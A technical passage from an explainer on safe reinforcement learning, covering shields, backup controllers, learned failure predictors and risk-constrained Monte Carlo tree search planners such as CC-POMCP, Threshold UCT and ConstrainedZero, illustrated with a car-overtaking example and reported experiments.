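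This design avoids the problem of the two corridors, where no shield could be both safe and maximally permissive. With a limit of 0.5, the robot has to divide its budget before chance sends it left or right. If it assigns 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, it may drive fast only on the left. Heck and colleagues' shields didn't know what the controller would have done on the other branch, but this design makes the controller provide that information. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove, under mild conditions, that in their worst-case model the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. If the ranges are right, the policies it admits are also safe in the real system.

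The tests covered a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and 95% confidence overall. The share of runs that broke the rule stayed within the limit. A shield built on plain frequencies earned high rewards but often exceeded the limit when samples were scarce. When the ranges were too wide, the robust method could not produce a shield, which is at least a clear warning. However, each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and even a result with no violations is compatible with a risk of up to 18%.

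The samples must include dangerous actions, because the shield needs a range for those too. In these experiments the samples came from a simulator, so a guarantee for the road would require a simulator whose probabilities match those of the road.

### Learning while a backup controller stands by

A machine can gather the data itself if it has a backup controller. Model predictive shielding allows a learned controller's command only if a simulation shows that the backup controller could still rescue the machine afterwards. Its safety proof requires an exact simulator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the simulator with a Gaussian process that learns from the machine's own runs.

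Each prediction is now an ellipsoid instead of a single point. The ellipsoid is a rounded region meant to contain the next state with high probability. The check predicts the result of applying the learned command, followed by several steps under the backup controller. The command passes if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside a region where the backup controller can hold the machine indefinitely. Calculating the ellipsoids by formula avoids the need for sampling. To certify a risk of at most 0.0001 with 99% confidence by sampling, the shield would need about 46,000 simulated runs at every step, all without a violation.

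The risks at each step add up to a bound on the risk of the whole run. With a tolerance of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the run is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of at least 0.90. Fixing the tolerances in advance keeps the total risk within its limit, but it is stricter than the limit requires. If a machine makes four decisions with a total limit of 0.1, each decision may carry a risk of at most 0.025. The shield then never allows an action with a risk of 0.1, although taking it once would be within the limit.

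Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem assumes smooth dynamics, correct confidence intervals, predictions close to a normal distribution, and a linear backup controller that provably keeps the machine safe within some region. At the end of training, the shielded controller had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs. Constrained policy optimisation scored between 0.90 and 1.00, and a Lagrangian method never stayed safe on four of the tasks. But the shielded machine broke its limits early in training, when the Gaussian process had too little data to give correct intervals. The theorem does not apply during that period, when the controller's choices are also closest to random.

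On the most complex task, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield replaced the learned command at every step, so the perfect safety record is due to the backup controller alone. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on how good the backup controller is and how large a region it can provably keep the system within.

In a second paper, *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli drop the requirement for a ready-made backup controller and train one alongside the controller that does the task. The backup controller learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, with a late violation counting as much as an early one. If the transition probabilities are known, this method is safe from the start of training. If the machine has to estimate them, or to learn the risk of each action directly, the safety check is only as good as the estimates,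 which are poor at first, when the backup controller has also had little training.

### Shielding without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model of the dynamics. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the lowest future cost the machine can still achieve after each action. The machine also has a risk budget. If the controller's mix of actions would exceed that budget, a shield blends in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the mix is within the budget.

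Suppose the controller of the car behind the lorry always proposes to overtake at once, the true collision risk of doing so is 0.01, and the limit is 0.002. If the critic estimates the risk correctly, the shield lets the car overtake at once one time in five and otherwise keeps it behind the lorry, for a total risk of 0.002. If the critic estimates the risk at 0.005, the shield lets the car overtake at once two times in five, and the true collision probability is 0.004, twice the limit.

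The guarantee makes this dependence explicit. If Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, the expected cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an extra cost of 10, which equals the whole limit in four of the six tasks used to test the method. The bound is also hard to use in practice because nobody can measure Δ while the machine is learning, since it includes errors for actions the machine has never taken.

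The six simulated tasks came from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with three training runs each. ProSh kept the cost below the limit throughout training on the two tasks that required running under a speed limit, and after a short initial period on the two that required circling inside a boundary. On the two that required driving to a goal around hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. The only method that always stayed within the limit on these last two tasks earned very little reward. ProSh is therefore much safer during training than the Lagrangian methods it was compared with, but, as expected from the theory, it does not strictly guarantee that the limit is kept.

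### Learned predictors of failure

A predictor of failure drops the proof as well and simply learns to recognise trouble early. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use one to decide when a driving policy should hand control to an expert, who may be a person, a rule-based program or another trained policy. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the probability c of a safety violation and an uncertainty σ. A weighted average combines them into a danger score:

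F = βc + (1 − β)σ.

The expert takes over when the score F exceeds a threshold, which drops when the networks' recent predictions have been wrong. For example, with β = 0.5, a violation probability of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.4, F is 0.3. If the threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the policy keeps control on a familiar road, where the threshold is near 0.6. The expert takes over on a road where the predictions keep failing, because the threshold falls below 0.3. The policy then learns by imitating the expert's actions.

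The scheme depends on the networks detecting danger early enough for the expert to act, and on the expert being able to handle the situation. If the networks give a low risk score just before a crash, nothing else stops the car. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations on new simulated routes, in recorded traffic scenarios, with pedestrians who step out from behind obstacles, and on a small real robot. These tests support using the predictor as an extra layer of protection, but they can't replace a bound that covers untested situations.

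### A wrong smoothness constant

Every guarantee that extends from tried actions to untried ones relies on some assumption about smoothness. In the SafeOpt example, the assumption was that performance changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. If the true figure is 4, the margin of 0.6 at setting 1.0 only protects settings within 0.15 of it. The algorithm would still certify 1.3 as safe, though the margin there could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6.

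Engineers can sometimes detect the mistake from data. If two runs with settings 0.1 apart differ by 0.3 in performance, the constant must be at least 3. But runs inside the certified region can't rule out a steep drop just outside it, and controllers do have such drops. A quadrotor may respond better as its gain increases, then start to oscillate when the gain is slightly too high. A cautious engineer could assume a constant of 6, but the region would then extend only 0.1 to each side instead of 0.3.

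Leaving out L, as in the quadrotor experiments, moves the assumption into the Gaussian process. Goodall and Belardinelli quote a standard formula for the width of its intervals:

β = B + 4s√(τ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here s is the size of the measurement noise, τ measures how much the data could reveal about the function, δ is the permitted probability of error, and B is an upper limit on how irregular the function is. With s = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.75, so β is 1.75 if the engineer assumes B = 1 and 3.75 if she assumes B = 3. In both cases, most of the width of the statistical interval comes from B, which she had to guess.

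### A start outside the safe region

The methods also need a safe starting point, and they differ in what happens without one. If SafeOpt's initial setting is harmful, the first run already does harm. Robust shielding produces no shield when the unavoidable risk from the starting state exceeds the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli's proof for the Gaussian process shield covers only machines that start inside the region where the backup controller can keep them. Without a safe start, ProSh still takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, but its bound no longer applies. If a car needs 25 metres to stop and has only 20, braking as hard as possible is still better than having no instruction.

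A setting that is safe at the start can also become unsafe later. A gain that an engineer certified on a calm day with a fresh battery may be harmful in wind with a worn battery. Basic SafeOpt assumes that a setting's expected performance never changes, so it still uses old results to classify settings as safe after conditions have changed. An engineer can add wind speed or battery voltage as a variable, but only if she anticipates that it matters and the machine can measure it.

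### When the machine can't see its state

A shield that misreads the state may approve a harmful action, even with a perfect model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by keeping a list of every state the machine might be in. After each action, a program makes a new list of the states that could follow from those on the old one and that fit the new sensor reading. The shield allows an action only if, for every possible next reading, a single plan would keep the machine safe whichever state on the new list is the true one.

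For example, the robot in front of the wall needs 6 free cells to accelerate safely from speed 2 to speed 3. If its sensor can't distinguish 5 free cells from 6, both stay on the list of possible states and the shield blocks the acceleration. The list contains no probabilities, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance restricts the robot as much as a likely one.

Carr and colleagues' shield is easier to build because it doesn't require probabilities. They need to know which transitions can occur, but not how often. If the shield only has to keep the machine out of certain states, the model can include transitions that never happen, which at worst makes the shield stricter. But if the model omits a transition that can happen, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, the guarantee no longer holds, as with any classical shield.

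The list alone does not make exploration safe, because it shows where the machine might be but not where an action will lead. When Carr and colleagues gave the list to learners without a shield, the learners still took harmful actions. A learner trained with the shield could remain safe after they gradually switched the shield off. Alshiekh and colleagues instead advise leaving the shield on, partly because the two groups have different purposes. Carr and colleagues have in mind overly strict shields, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not safety-critical. Leaving the shield on is still the right advice for a car among pedestrians.

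### Errors that the model's uncertainty misses

Most of these methods are cautious where the model's uncertainty is large, so they don't protect against errors the model makes where its uncertainty is small. The Gaussian process shield of Goodall and Belardinelli assumes that predictions follow a normal distribution, which could cause such errors. They tested this assumption with 5,000 sampled predictions for each step. Most steps passed on the pole-balancing task, but on the obstacle tasks every step from the twelfth to the last failed. The deviations may be harmless, since a test with so many samples detects even small ones. The samples can't confirm this, however, because at a tolerance of 0.0001 the relevant events are so rare that fewer than one is expected in 5,000 samples.

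An ensemble can also simply underestimate its uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict a car's stopping distance on wet leaves as 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 metres, and each gives its own prediction a spread of 1 metre. Hu and colleagues measure uncertainty as the average of these spreads, which here is 1 metre. But the five predictions have a standard deviation of about 7 metres, and this disagreement is a better sign that the networks had too little training data on wet leaves. Measuring disagreement would not help if all five networks had been trained on the same dry roads and predicted 20 metres. Lowering the threshold after a wrong prediction doesn't help with the first patch of leaves either, because the error only shows once the car has failed to slow down as predicted.

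## How does tree search find the most useful manoeuvre within a risk limit?

A controller that has a model of the traffic can try out manoeuvres in simulation before it commits to one. It can't simulate every possible future, because choosing among three manoeuvres at each of ten decisions gives 59,049 sequences, and other drivers can respond to each sequence in many ways. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates only some of these futures and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones.

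### The four phases of MCTS

The search builds a tree with the present state at its root. Branches stand for actions and their outcomes, and they lead to nodes that stand for later states. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner follows a rule that picks one action after another until it reaches the edge of the tree.
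2. Expansion: it adds a node for an action that it has not yet tried there.
3. Simulation: a simple default policy, which may be random, continues from the new node, and the planner records the utility.
4. Backpropagation: the planner updates the average utility and the number of visits for every node on the path.

When time runs out, the machine carries out the best action at the root, observes what happens and searches again from the new state.

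The most common selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In state s it picks the action a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average utility of the simulations that took action a in s, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the total number of simulations that passed through s. The second term is a bonus for actions with few simulations, and the constant C sets its size. Suppose the car behind the lorry has run 100 simulations. The table shows utilities divided by 6, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and uses C = √2, the usual value for that range.

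| Manoeuvre | Simulations | Average utility | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 5 | 0.17 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| Wait for a clear gap | 15 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.45 |
| Overtake at once | 80 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.34 |

Staying behind has the lowest average but gets the next simulation, because five tries give little evidence of its value. Its score then drops to about 1.41, so the search simulates waiting for a gap next.

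Steering angles and braking forces are continuous, so every node would have infinitely many branches. A planner can limit the branches with progressive widening, which adds a new action to a node only when N(s)^α is at least the number of actions already there, where N(s) is the number of visits to the node. With α = 0.5, a node with 100 visits has about ten actions.

With enough simulations, UCT should settle on the best action, but researchers disagree about the original proof of this. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a later analysis rejected the proof because it wrongly assumed that simulated returns are independent. The returns at a node depend on choices further down the tree, which the search is still revising. Newer proofs use a larger bonus, proportional to √(√N(s) / N(s, a)).

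### What a cost limit breaks

Plain MCTS would make the car overtake at once, because it maximises only utility. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) argue in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* that the obvious fix, pruning every action whose average cost exceeds the limit, can reject policies that meet the limit.

In the lorry example, the planner prunes immediate overtaking because its collision probability of 0.01 is above the limit of 0.002. This rules out the best policy, which overtakes immediately in one encounter out of nine and earns 4.22, so the car can earn at most 4. Waiting for a gap has a collision probability of only 0.001, but in about one search out of ten, at least one of the first hundred simulated waits happens to end in a crash. The estimated risk is then at least 0.01, so the planner prunes waiting too. It runs no more simulations of waiting that could correct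 the estimate, and the car stays behind the lorry.

When the risk limit covers a whole trip, the planner has to track how much of it is left, because it searches again after every action. If each search starts with the full limit, the risks can add up to more than the limit, as with the shield that allowed a risk of 0.1 four times in a row.

### CC-POMCP: one penalty weight for the whole search

Lee and colleagues' own planner, CC-POMCP, moves the Lagrangian penalty into the search. They designed it for machines that can't observe their full state, so its nodes stand for histories of actions and observations. It differs from plain MCTS in three respects:

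1. The selection rule uses Q_R − λQ_C in place of Q, where Q_R is the average utility and Q_C the average cost of an action.
2. After every simulation, the planner raises λ if the best action at the root costs more than the limit, and lowers it if that action costs less.
3. When time is up, it looks for actions at the root whose penalised scores are tied, or nearly so, and mixes them so that the expected cost equals the limit.

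In the lorry example, λ should settle near 222, where overtaking at once and waiting both score 3.78. The planner then mixes them in the right proportion, 1 to 8. Lee and colleagues prove that λ approaches its best value, assuming that UCT's estimates converge as claimed in the disputed analysis.

The weakness is that λ is a single number. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold UCT*, point out that until λ is close to its best value, the simulations follow policies that are either too cautious or too reckless, so the planner gathers data in the wrong parts of the tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) adds that a single weight makes the planner short-sighted, because the best plan may need a different trade-off at later steps. It proposes giving each node its own weight, which starts at the parent's value and then adjusts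 to the costs in the part of the tree below.

CC-POMCP can also exceed the limit on expected cost because of how it updates that limit after an action. The extended version of *Threshold UCT* (2024) gives an example with a limit of 0.5. An action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The bad state has an unavoidable cost of 1, which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected cost. In the good state, the machine can avoid all cost or accept some in return for reward. It must avoid all cost there, because the bad state already accounts for the whole limit. But CC-POMCP's update depends on which action the machine took and not on which state followed. The limit is therefore still 0.5 in the good state, and the machine uses all of it, so the total expected cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

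Lee and colleagues explain that the correct new limit can be read from the search tree, at the node for the action and the observation that followed, but the formula in their algorithm leaves out the observation.

### RAMCP: search first, then apply the limit

RAMCP applies the limit only after the search. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) introduced the planner to find policies with a high expected utility that also keep the utility above a threshold with a given probability. Kurečka and colleagues tested it on problems with a cost limit. In that setting, it first runs ordinary UCT, ignoring cost. It then treats the finished tree as if it were the whole problem and solves a linear program for the action probabilities that give the highest utility within the limit.

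The linear program's solution is exact only for the tree it receives. UCT runs most of its simulations where utility is high, so a slow detour around a dangerous junction gets few of them, and the program has poor estimates for a route that the limit may require. RAMCP also has a flaw in how it updates the limit, which can grow on average from step to step until it no longer restricts anything.

### Threshold UCT: a curve at every node

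Kurečka and colleagues' planner, Threshold UCT, replaces the single weight with a curve at every node. The curve gives the highest utility the machine can still achieve at each level of expected cost. Because the machine may choose between actions at random, the curve is made of straight segments, and the planner stores only the corners. For the lorry, the corners, written as (expected cost, utility), are (0, 1), (0.001, 4) and (0.01, 6). Each point on the line between two corners represents a random choice between their two manoeuvres.

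The four phases remain, with these changes:

1. During selection, the planner draws each action from the mixture that its curves show to be best for the current limit. An exploration bonus shifts the curves of rarely tried actions towards lower cost and higher utility.
2. After the default policy has run from a new node, the planner stores the resulting cost and utility as a first point on that node's curve. It also adds the point (0, 0), so that the node counts as possibly harmless until the search knows more.
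3. During backpropagation, it recalculates the curves along the path. For an action with several outcomes, it picks a point from each outcome's curve, weights the points by the outcomes' probabilities and adds the immediate cost and reward. A node's curve combines those of its actions and omits every point that some mixture of other points beats.

For example, the planner discards every mixture of staying behind and overtaking immediately, because a mixture that includes waiting gives a higher reward at the same risk.

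To choose a real action, Threshold UCT switches off the exploration bonus and finds the corners on either side of the limit. The limit of 0.002 lies between waiting, at 0.001, and overtaking at once, at 0.01. The planner chooses the riskier action with probability

(0.002 − 0.001) / (0.01 − 0.001) = 1/9,

which is the exact solution of the problem. If every corner were above the limit, it would take the action with the lowest expected cost, and if every corner were below, the one with the highest utility.

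The planner then updates the limit in two stages. It first sets the limit to the risk of the corner that the draw selected, which is 0.001 if the car waits and 0.01 if it overtakes at once. The average is 8/9 × 0.001 + 1/9 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the draw leaves the total risk unchanged. The planner then divides this limit among the possible outcomes, according to the points it combined to get the corner. When the car overtakes at once, the possible crash accounts for the whole 0.01, so after a successful overtaking manoeuvre the limit is 0 for the rest of the encounter. In the example where CC-POMCP fails, the limit becomes 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, and the total risk stays at 0.5.

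Estimates from a short search are often wrong, so the update allows for error. If the limit is higher than any estimated risk for an action, the update spreads the surplus over the possible outcomes instead of discarding it, because the estimates may be too low. If the limit is lower than the lowest risk estimated to be achievable, the update assigns the whole shortfall to the outcome that occurred, which makes the next limit stricter.

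The point (0, 0) makes the search optimistic about cost. This does no harm in a simulation, but nodes at the edge of the tree still have optimistic estimates when the planner chooses the real action. For example, if the robot is moving at speed 2 with 5 free cells between itself and a wall, accelerating will make it crash two steps later whatever it does. A tree only two steps deep ends just before the crash, at a node that still counts as possibly harmless, so Threshold UCT needs a third step to detect that accelerating is fatal. A shield built by backward search has already removed the state that the robot would accelerate into.

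### What the convergence theorem promises

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the limit, Threshold UCT's expected cost will exceed the limit by no more than any chosen margin, however small, given enough simulations per decision. The proof requires only that the search visit every possible history often enough to estimate the transition probabilities closely, so it doesn't depend on the disputed analysis of UCT.

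The theorem gives no formula for n. Its proof relies on the exploration bonus, which guarantees that even unattractive actions are tried. The guaranteed number of tries grows with the logarithm of the number of visits to the node. Leaving constants aside, an unattractive action gets about 14 tries after a million visits, and an unattractive action one level below it gets about 3. A search that has to cover every history many steps deep would need far more simulations than any vehicle could run in the time available.

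The theorem also guarantees nothing about utility, since a planner that always took the action with the lowest expected cost would satisfy it equally well. And because ε must be above 0, the theorem does not guarantee a limit of zero for any finite number of simulations. Only experiments can show whether the planner finds useful manoeuvres in the time available.

### Gridworlds and Manhattan

Kurečka and colleagues compared the three planners on grid mazes and on a delivery-like task in Manhattan. In the mazes, a robot collects gold and avoids traps, and in some versions it may slip sideways. In the Avoid task, a trap can destroy the robot, which brings a penalty of 1 and ends the run. In SoftAvoid, each trap brings a smaller, fixed penalty and the run continues. The small mazes have about 1,000 states and the large ones about 10¹⁷.

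In Manhattan, a vehicle moves between 250 junctions, and travel times vary at random in line with recorded traffic. Eight places request maintenance from time to time, and the vehicle may accept or decline each request. It earns a reward of 1 for each job it accepts. Each late arrival counts 0.1 towards the risk limit, so a limit of 0.3 allows three late arrivals per run on average.

The researchers ran each configuration of map, limit and other settings 300 times. Every planner had a fixed time per decision, up to 25 milliseconds in small mazes, 50 in large ones and 500 in Manhattan. The table shows results at the longest time allowed, as the share of configurations in which the average cost over the 300 runs was within the limit.

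| Task | CC-POMCP | RAMCP | Threshold UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small mazes | 59% | 69% | 78% |
| Avoid, large mazes | 77% | 40% | 76% |
| SoftAvoid, small mazes | 92% | 70% | 96% |
| SoftAvoid, large mazes | 91% | 52% | 81% |
| Manhattan | 94% | 25% | about 74% |

CC-POMCP met the limit in Manhattan more often than Threshold UCT because it declined almost every job. In configurations where both planners kept acceptably close to the limit, Threshold UCT collected up to ten times as much reward. RAMCP collected about as much reward as Threshold UCT where it met the limit, but it usually exceeded the limit in Manhattan.

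The 74% figure understates how well Threshold UCT keeps to the limit. The algorithm is designed to use the whole limit, and a planner whose true average cost equalled the limit would fail this test about half the time by chance. Kurečka and colleagues therefore added a looser test, which requires statistical evidence that the true average is at most 0.05 above the limit. Threshold UCT passed it in all Manhattan configurations and in 87% of those with small Avoid mazes.

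A tolerance of 0.05 would be very large for a car, at 25 times the whole limit in the lorry example. The limits in the experiments were also generous. In some Avoid mazes, the robot could meet the limit with a 35% chance of being destroyed. The results therefore show that Threshold UCT balances utility and risk well when harm is common enough to appear in a few hundred simulations. In Manhattan it ran about 390 simulations per decision, and an accident with a probability of 0.002 would appear in none of them nearly half the time.

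### When the average hides a reckless act

Even with perfect estimates, Threshold UCT makes the car overtake the lorry immediately in one of every nine encounters, at five times the permitted risk. The constrained problem allows this, so preventing it would require formulating the problem differently.

Tree search can also limit the cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average cost. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, resembles CC-POMCP but penalises this tail cost and keeps a separate penalty weight and remaining limit at every node. When an action has few simulations, the planner raises its estimates of both the action's utility and its tail cost.

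Few simulations end up in the tail, so estimates of it are poor. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the estimated tail cost is within the limit, the true one exceeds it by at most ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that every node inside the tree has at least

N = 4 ln(2K/δ) / ((1 − α)² ε²)

visits. K is the number of limits, 1 − α is the share of outcomes that counts as the tail, and the cost of each step is between 0 and 1. For one limit on the worst 5% of outcomes, with ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, N is about 2.4 million visits to every node. No planner could do this between two steering commands. A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated tail cost that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Zhang and colleagues report that both versions did better than earlier planners in simulated tests. The size of the margin depends on a constant that the theory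 takes as known, and they write that they did not use this knowledge in the experiments.

However, a tail limit would not stop the reckless overtaking. When every collision counts the same, as in the lorry example, a tail limit works like a limit on the average, so it does not control how the risk is spread over the encounters, which is the problem here.

Santos and colleagues drop the limit and change what the planner minimises. Their entropic risk measure of a total cost z is

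(1/β) ln E[exp(βz)],

where a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. If a crash costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, a crash probability of 0.01 counts as 0.017 with β = 1 and as 0.54 with β = 10. This measure always has an optimal policy that never randomises, so no car would draw lots about overtaking. In a simulated task where a robot packs groceries into bags, increasing β from 1 to 25 reduced the number of crushed or spilled items over 500 episodes from 40 to 7. An older risk-aware planner that they adapted to the same measure did equally well, with a drop from 40 to 5. But β has the same drawback as a fixed penalty, because its value doesn't tell an engineer what accident rate to expect.

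### Pruning with a safety predictor

The most direct reply to the objection is to prune any single action that is too risky. Pruning failed earlier partly because risk estimates from a few simulations are so noisy. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) avoids this noise by training a safety predictor before deployment. The method assumes that engineers have two simulators, an accurate one too slow for planning and a rough one that is fast enough.

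In the slow simulator, a planner with a Lagrangian penalty collects runs at many values of the penalty. These runs range from reckless to cautious, so many pass through states where the choice of action determines whether the machine stays within the limit. Several neural networks then learn to predict the future cost of each action. During operation, the planner adds this prediction to the costs already incurred on the path from the root and prunes the branch if the sum exceeds the limit. With an accurate predictor, the planner behind the lorry would always prune overtaking at once and never prune waiting. The car would give up 0.22 of utility and never take five times the permitted risk.

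Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS on Rocksample, a simulated task in which a rover collects valuable rocks and each use of its sensor counts towards a limit. On grids of three sizes, C-MCTS earned more reward with about 1,000 simulations per decision than CC-POMCP did with about a million. It also broke the limit less often.

The planner's treatment of uncertainty is questionable. If the networks disagree too much about an action, the planner ignores their prediction and leaves the branch in the tree. Unfamiliar actions can therefore stay in the tree without a safety check, whereas most methods for safe exploration forbid an action until there is evidence that it is safe. In one Rocksample test, a strict threshold for disagreement made the planner ignore most predictions, and the average cost rose above the limit. With a looser threshold, the average cost stayed below the limit.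 For a vehicle, an engineer could reverse the rule and prune actions when the networks disagree too much, although this would also remove some useful manoeuvres.

C-MCTS has a convergence argument but no bound on the risk. The argument is that whenever the predictor underestimates a cost, the planner will break the limit in the slow simulator, and the next round of training will correct the error. The argument applies only to situations that the simulator has produced.

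### A search is only as safe as the futures it simulates

All these planners estimate risk from simulated futures and enforce the limit on those estimates. Suppose the simulator makes oncoming drivers slightly too considerate, so that the estimated collision probability of overtaking at once is 0.005 when the true probability is 0.01. Threshold UCT then overtakes at once in one encounter out of four. It calculates a total risk of exactly 0.002, which is the limit, but the true risk is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.0033. Because the planner uses up the whole limit, any underestimate of the risk leads to a violation.

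Longer searches don't correct errors in the planning simulator. Parthasarathy and colleagues showed this on a small grid where a machine had to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares. On the top squares, wind pushed the machine down one square with probability 0.3, but the planning simulator had no wind. CC-POMCP ran about a million simulations per decision and still used the route along the top, because without wind it was as good as the other route, and the wind blew the machine into unsafe squares. C-MCTS planned with the same simulator and only 512 simulations. Its safety predictor was trained in a different simulator with a wind probability of 0.25, which was close enough to 0.3 for the predictor to prune the windy route, and C-MCTS had no violations in 100 runs.

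With the predictor, the method still depends on a simulator, though a different one. In another Rocksample test, the training simulator overstated the rover's sensor accuracy by up to 32.5%, and the rover exceeded the risk limit more often than it did after training with a smaller error.

Sensor errors can also make a search start from an inaccurate picture of the current situation. If the sensors place a cyclist half a metre too far to the right, every simulated future contains that error. Stegmaier, Kurzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Environments with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, therefore use the known accuracy of the sensors to sample many possible current situations, and build a separate search tree for each. The final choice takes the spread of the results into account. Suppose that overtaking goes well in 19 of 20 sampled situations and ends in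 a collision in one, while braking is acceptable in all 20. Overtaking may have the better average result, but braking is better when the manoeuvres are judged by their worst 5% of results. In simulated traffic with sensor errors, taking the spread into account produced considerably safer trajectories than ignoring it.

The method assumes that sensor errors are centred on zero and independent of each other. It accounts for a cyclist who is half a metre from her measured position, but not one the sensors failed to detect.

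## How does search make the learned controller itself better?

A tree search usually finds a better action than the controller would have chosen alone. The planners described so far carry out that action and discard the search results. A learning algorithm can instead train the controller to choose such actions itself, so the next search starts from a better controller.

### The search-and-imitate loop

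The program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in this way. Its successor MuZero also learned the model in which it searched, instead of starting with the rules of the game. Both use a neural network with two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability P(s, a) for each action a in state s, and the value head estimates the utility still to come. The loop has three steps:

1. The machine plays or drives through many episodes. At each step it runs a search guided by the network and acts on the result.
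2. The program stores each state together with the search's preferences among the actions and the utility that the machine went on to earn.
3. It trains the policy head to reproduce those preferences and the value head to predict that utility. The next round uses the new network.

The network also makes each search cheaper. The selection rule becomes

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

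so actions that the policy head favours get most of the early simulations. The value head's estimate replaces the long simulated run from each new node, so the tree can be shallower.

AlphaZero uses the share of simulations that each action received as the search's preference. In the lorry example, 5 of the search's 100 simulations went to staying behind, 15 to waiting for a gap and 80 to overtaking at once. If the network at first gave each manoeuvre a probability of one third, training would move these probabilities towards 5%, 15% and 80%. The search's preferences are usually a better guide than the network's first output because they account for simulated consequences. They may be worse if the search is very short or its model is wrong.

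The same example shows how the loop can make the controller less safe. AlphaZero's search maximises only utility, so each round makes the car more likely to overtake at once, which carries five times the permitted risk. A search with a risk limit gives the network a safer policy to imitate, but the network never copies it exactly. The best policy within the limit overtakes at once with probability 1/9. If the network learns a probability of 0.15 instead, the collision risk is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.15, or about 0.0024, which exceeds the limit of 0.002. The search also relies on the network's own estimates. If these are too favourable for a dangerous manoeuvre, the search selects it more often, and the network then learns to do the same.

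### ConstrainedZero

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) adds a third head to the network to predict the probability of failure. This head is trained to predict a label of 1 for every step of an episode that ended in failure and 0 for all other steps. The method is designed for machines that can't observe their full state, so the network's input is a summary of where the machine might be.

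During the search, each simulation combines the probability p of failing now with the predicted probability p′ of failing later:

p + (1 − p)p′.

With p = 0.004 and p′ = 0.005, the result is about 0.009. An extra weight can make later failures count less. The planner averages the results for each action and applies AlphaZero's selection rule only to actions whose average is within the limit.

Sometimes no action passes, either because every action is too risky or because the network overestimates the risk. Each node therefore has its own limit, which starts at the target Δ₀. When the estimate for the latest action is above the node's limit, the limit rises by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a small step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. The program then keeps the limit between the lowest and highest estimates at that node, so at least one action always passes. The search uses the larger of the node's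 limit and the target, so the adjustment can only loosen the target.

The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that widens a prediction interval when an observation falls outside it. ConstrainedZero's rule, however, compares the network-based estimate with the limit and uses no observed failures. It can't distinguish whether a high estimate reflects real danger or a network that overestimates risk, so it loosens the limit in both cases. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the result may differ from the target when the estimates are approximate.

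They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a machine with a noisy position sensor had to stop close to a target point. In the second, an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft with few alerts and reversals of direction. In the third, the controller had to store carbon dioxide underground without a leak. The table shows the failure rate and the average return over 100 runs. The scale of the returns differs between tasks.

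| Version | Finding the target (limit 0.01) | Aircraft (limit 0.01) | Carbon storage (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Fixed limit | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without a trained network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Policy head without search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |

The fixed limit surprisingly led to more failures, even though it is never looser than the adaptive one. A likely reason is that the program multiplies an action's score by 0 if the action is above the limit. If every action is above the fixed limit, they all score 0, and the scores don't steer the search toward the least dangerous one. With the adaptive limit, the least dangerous action still passes.

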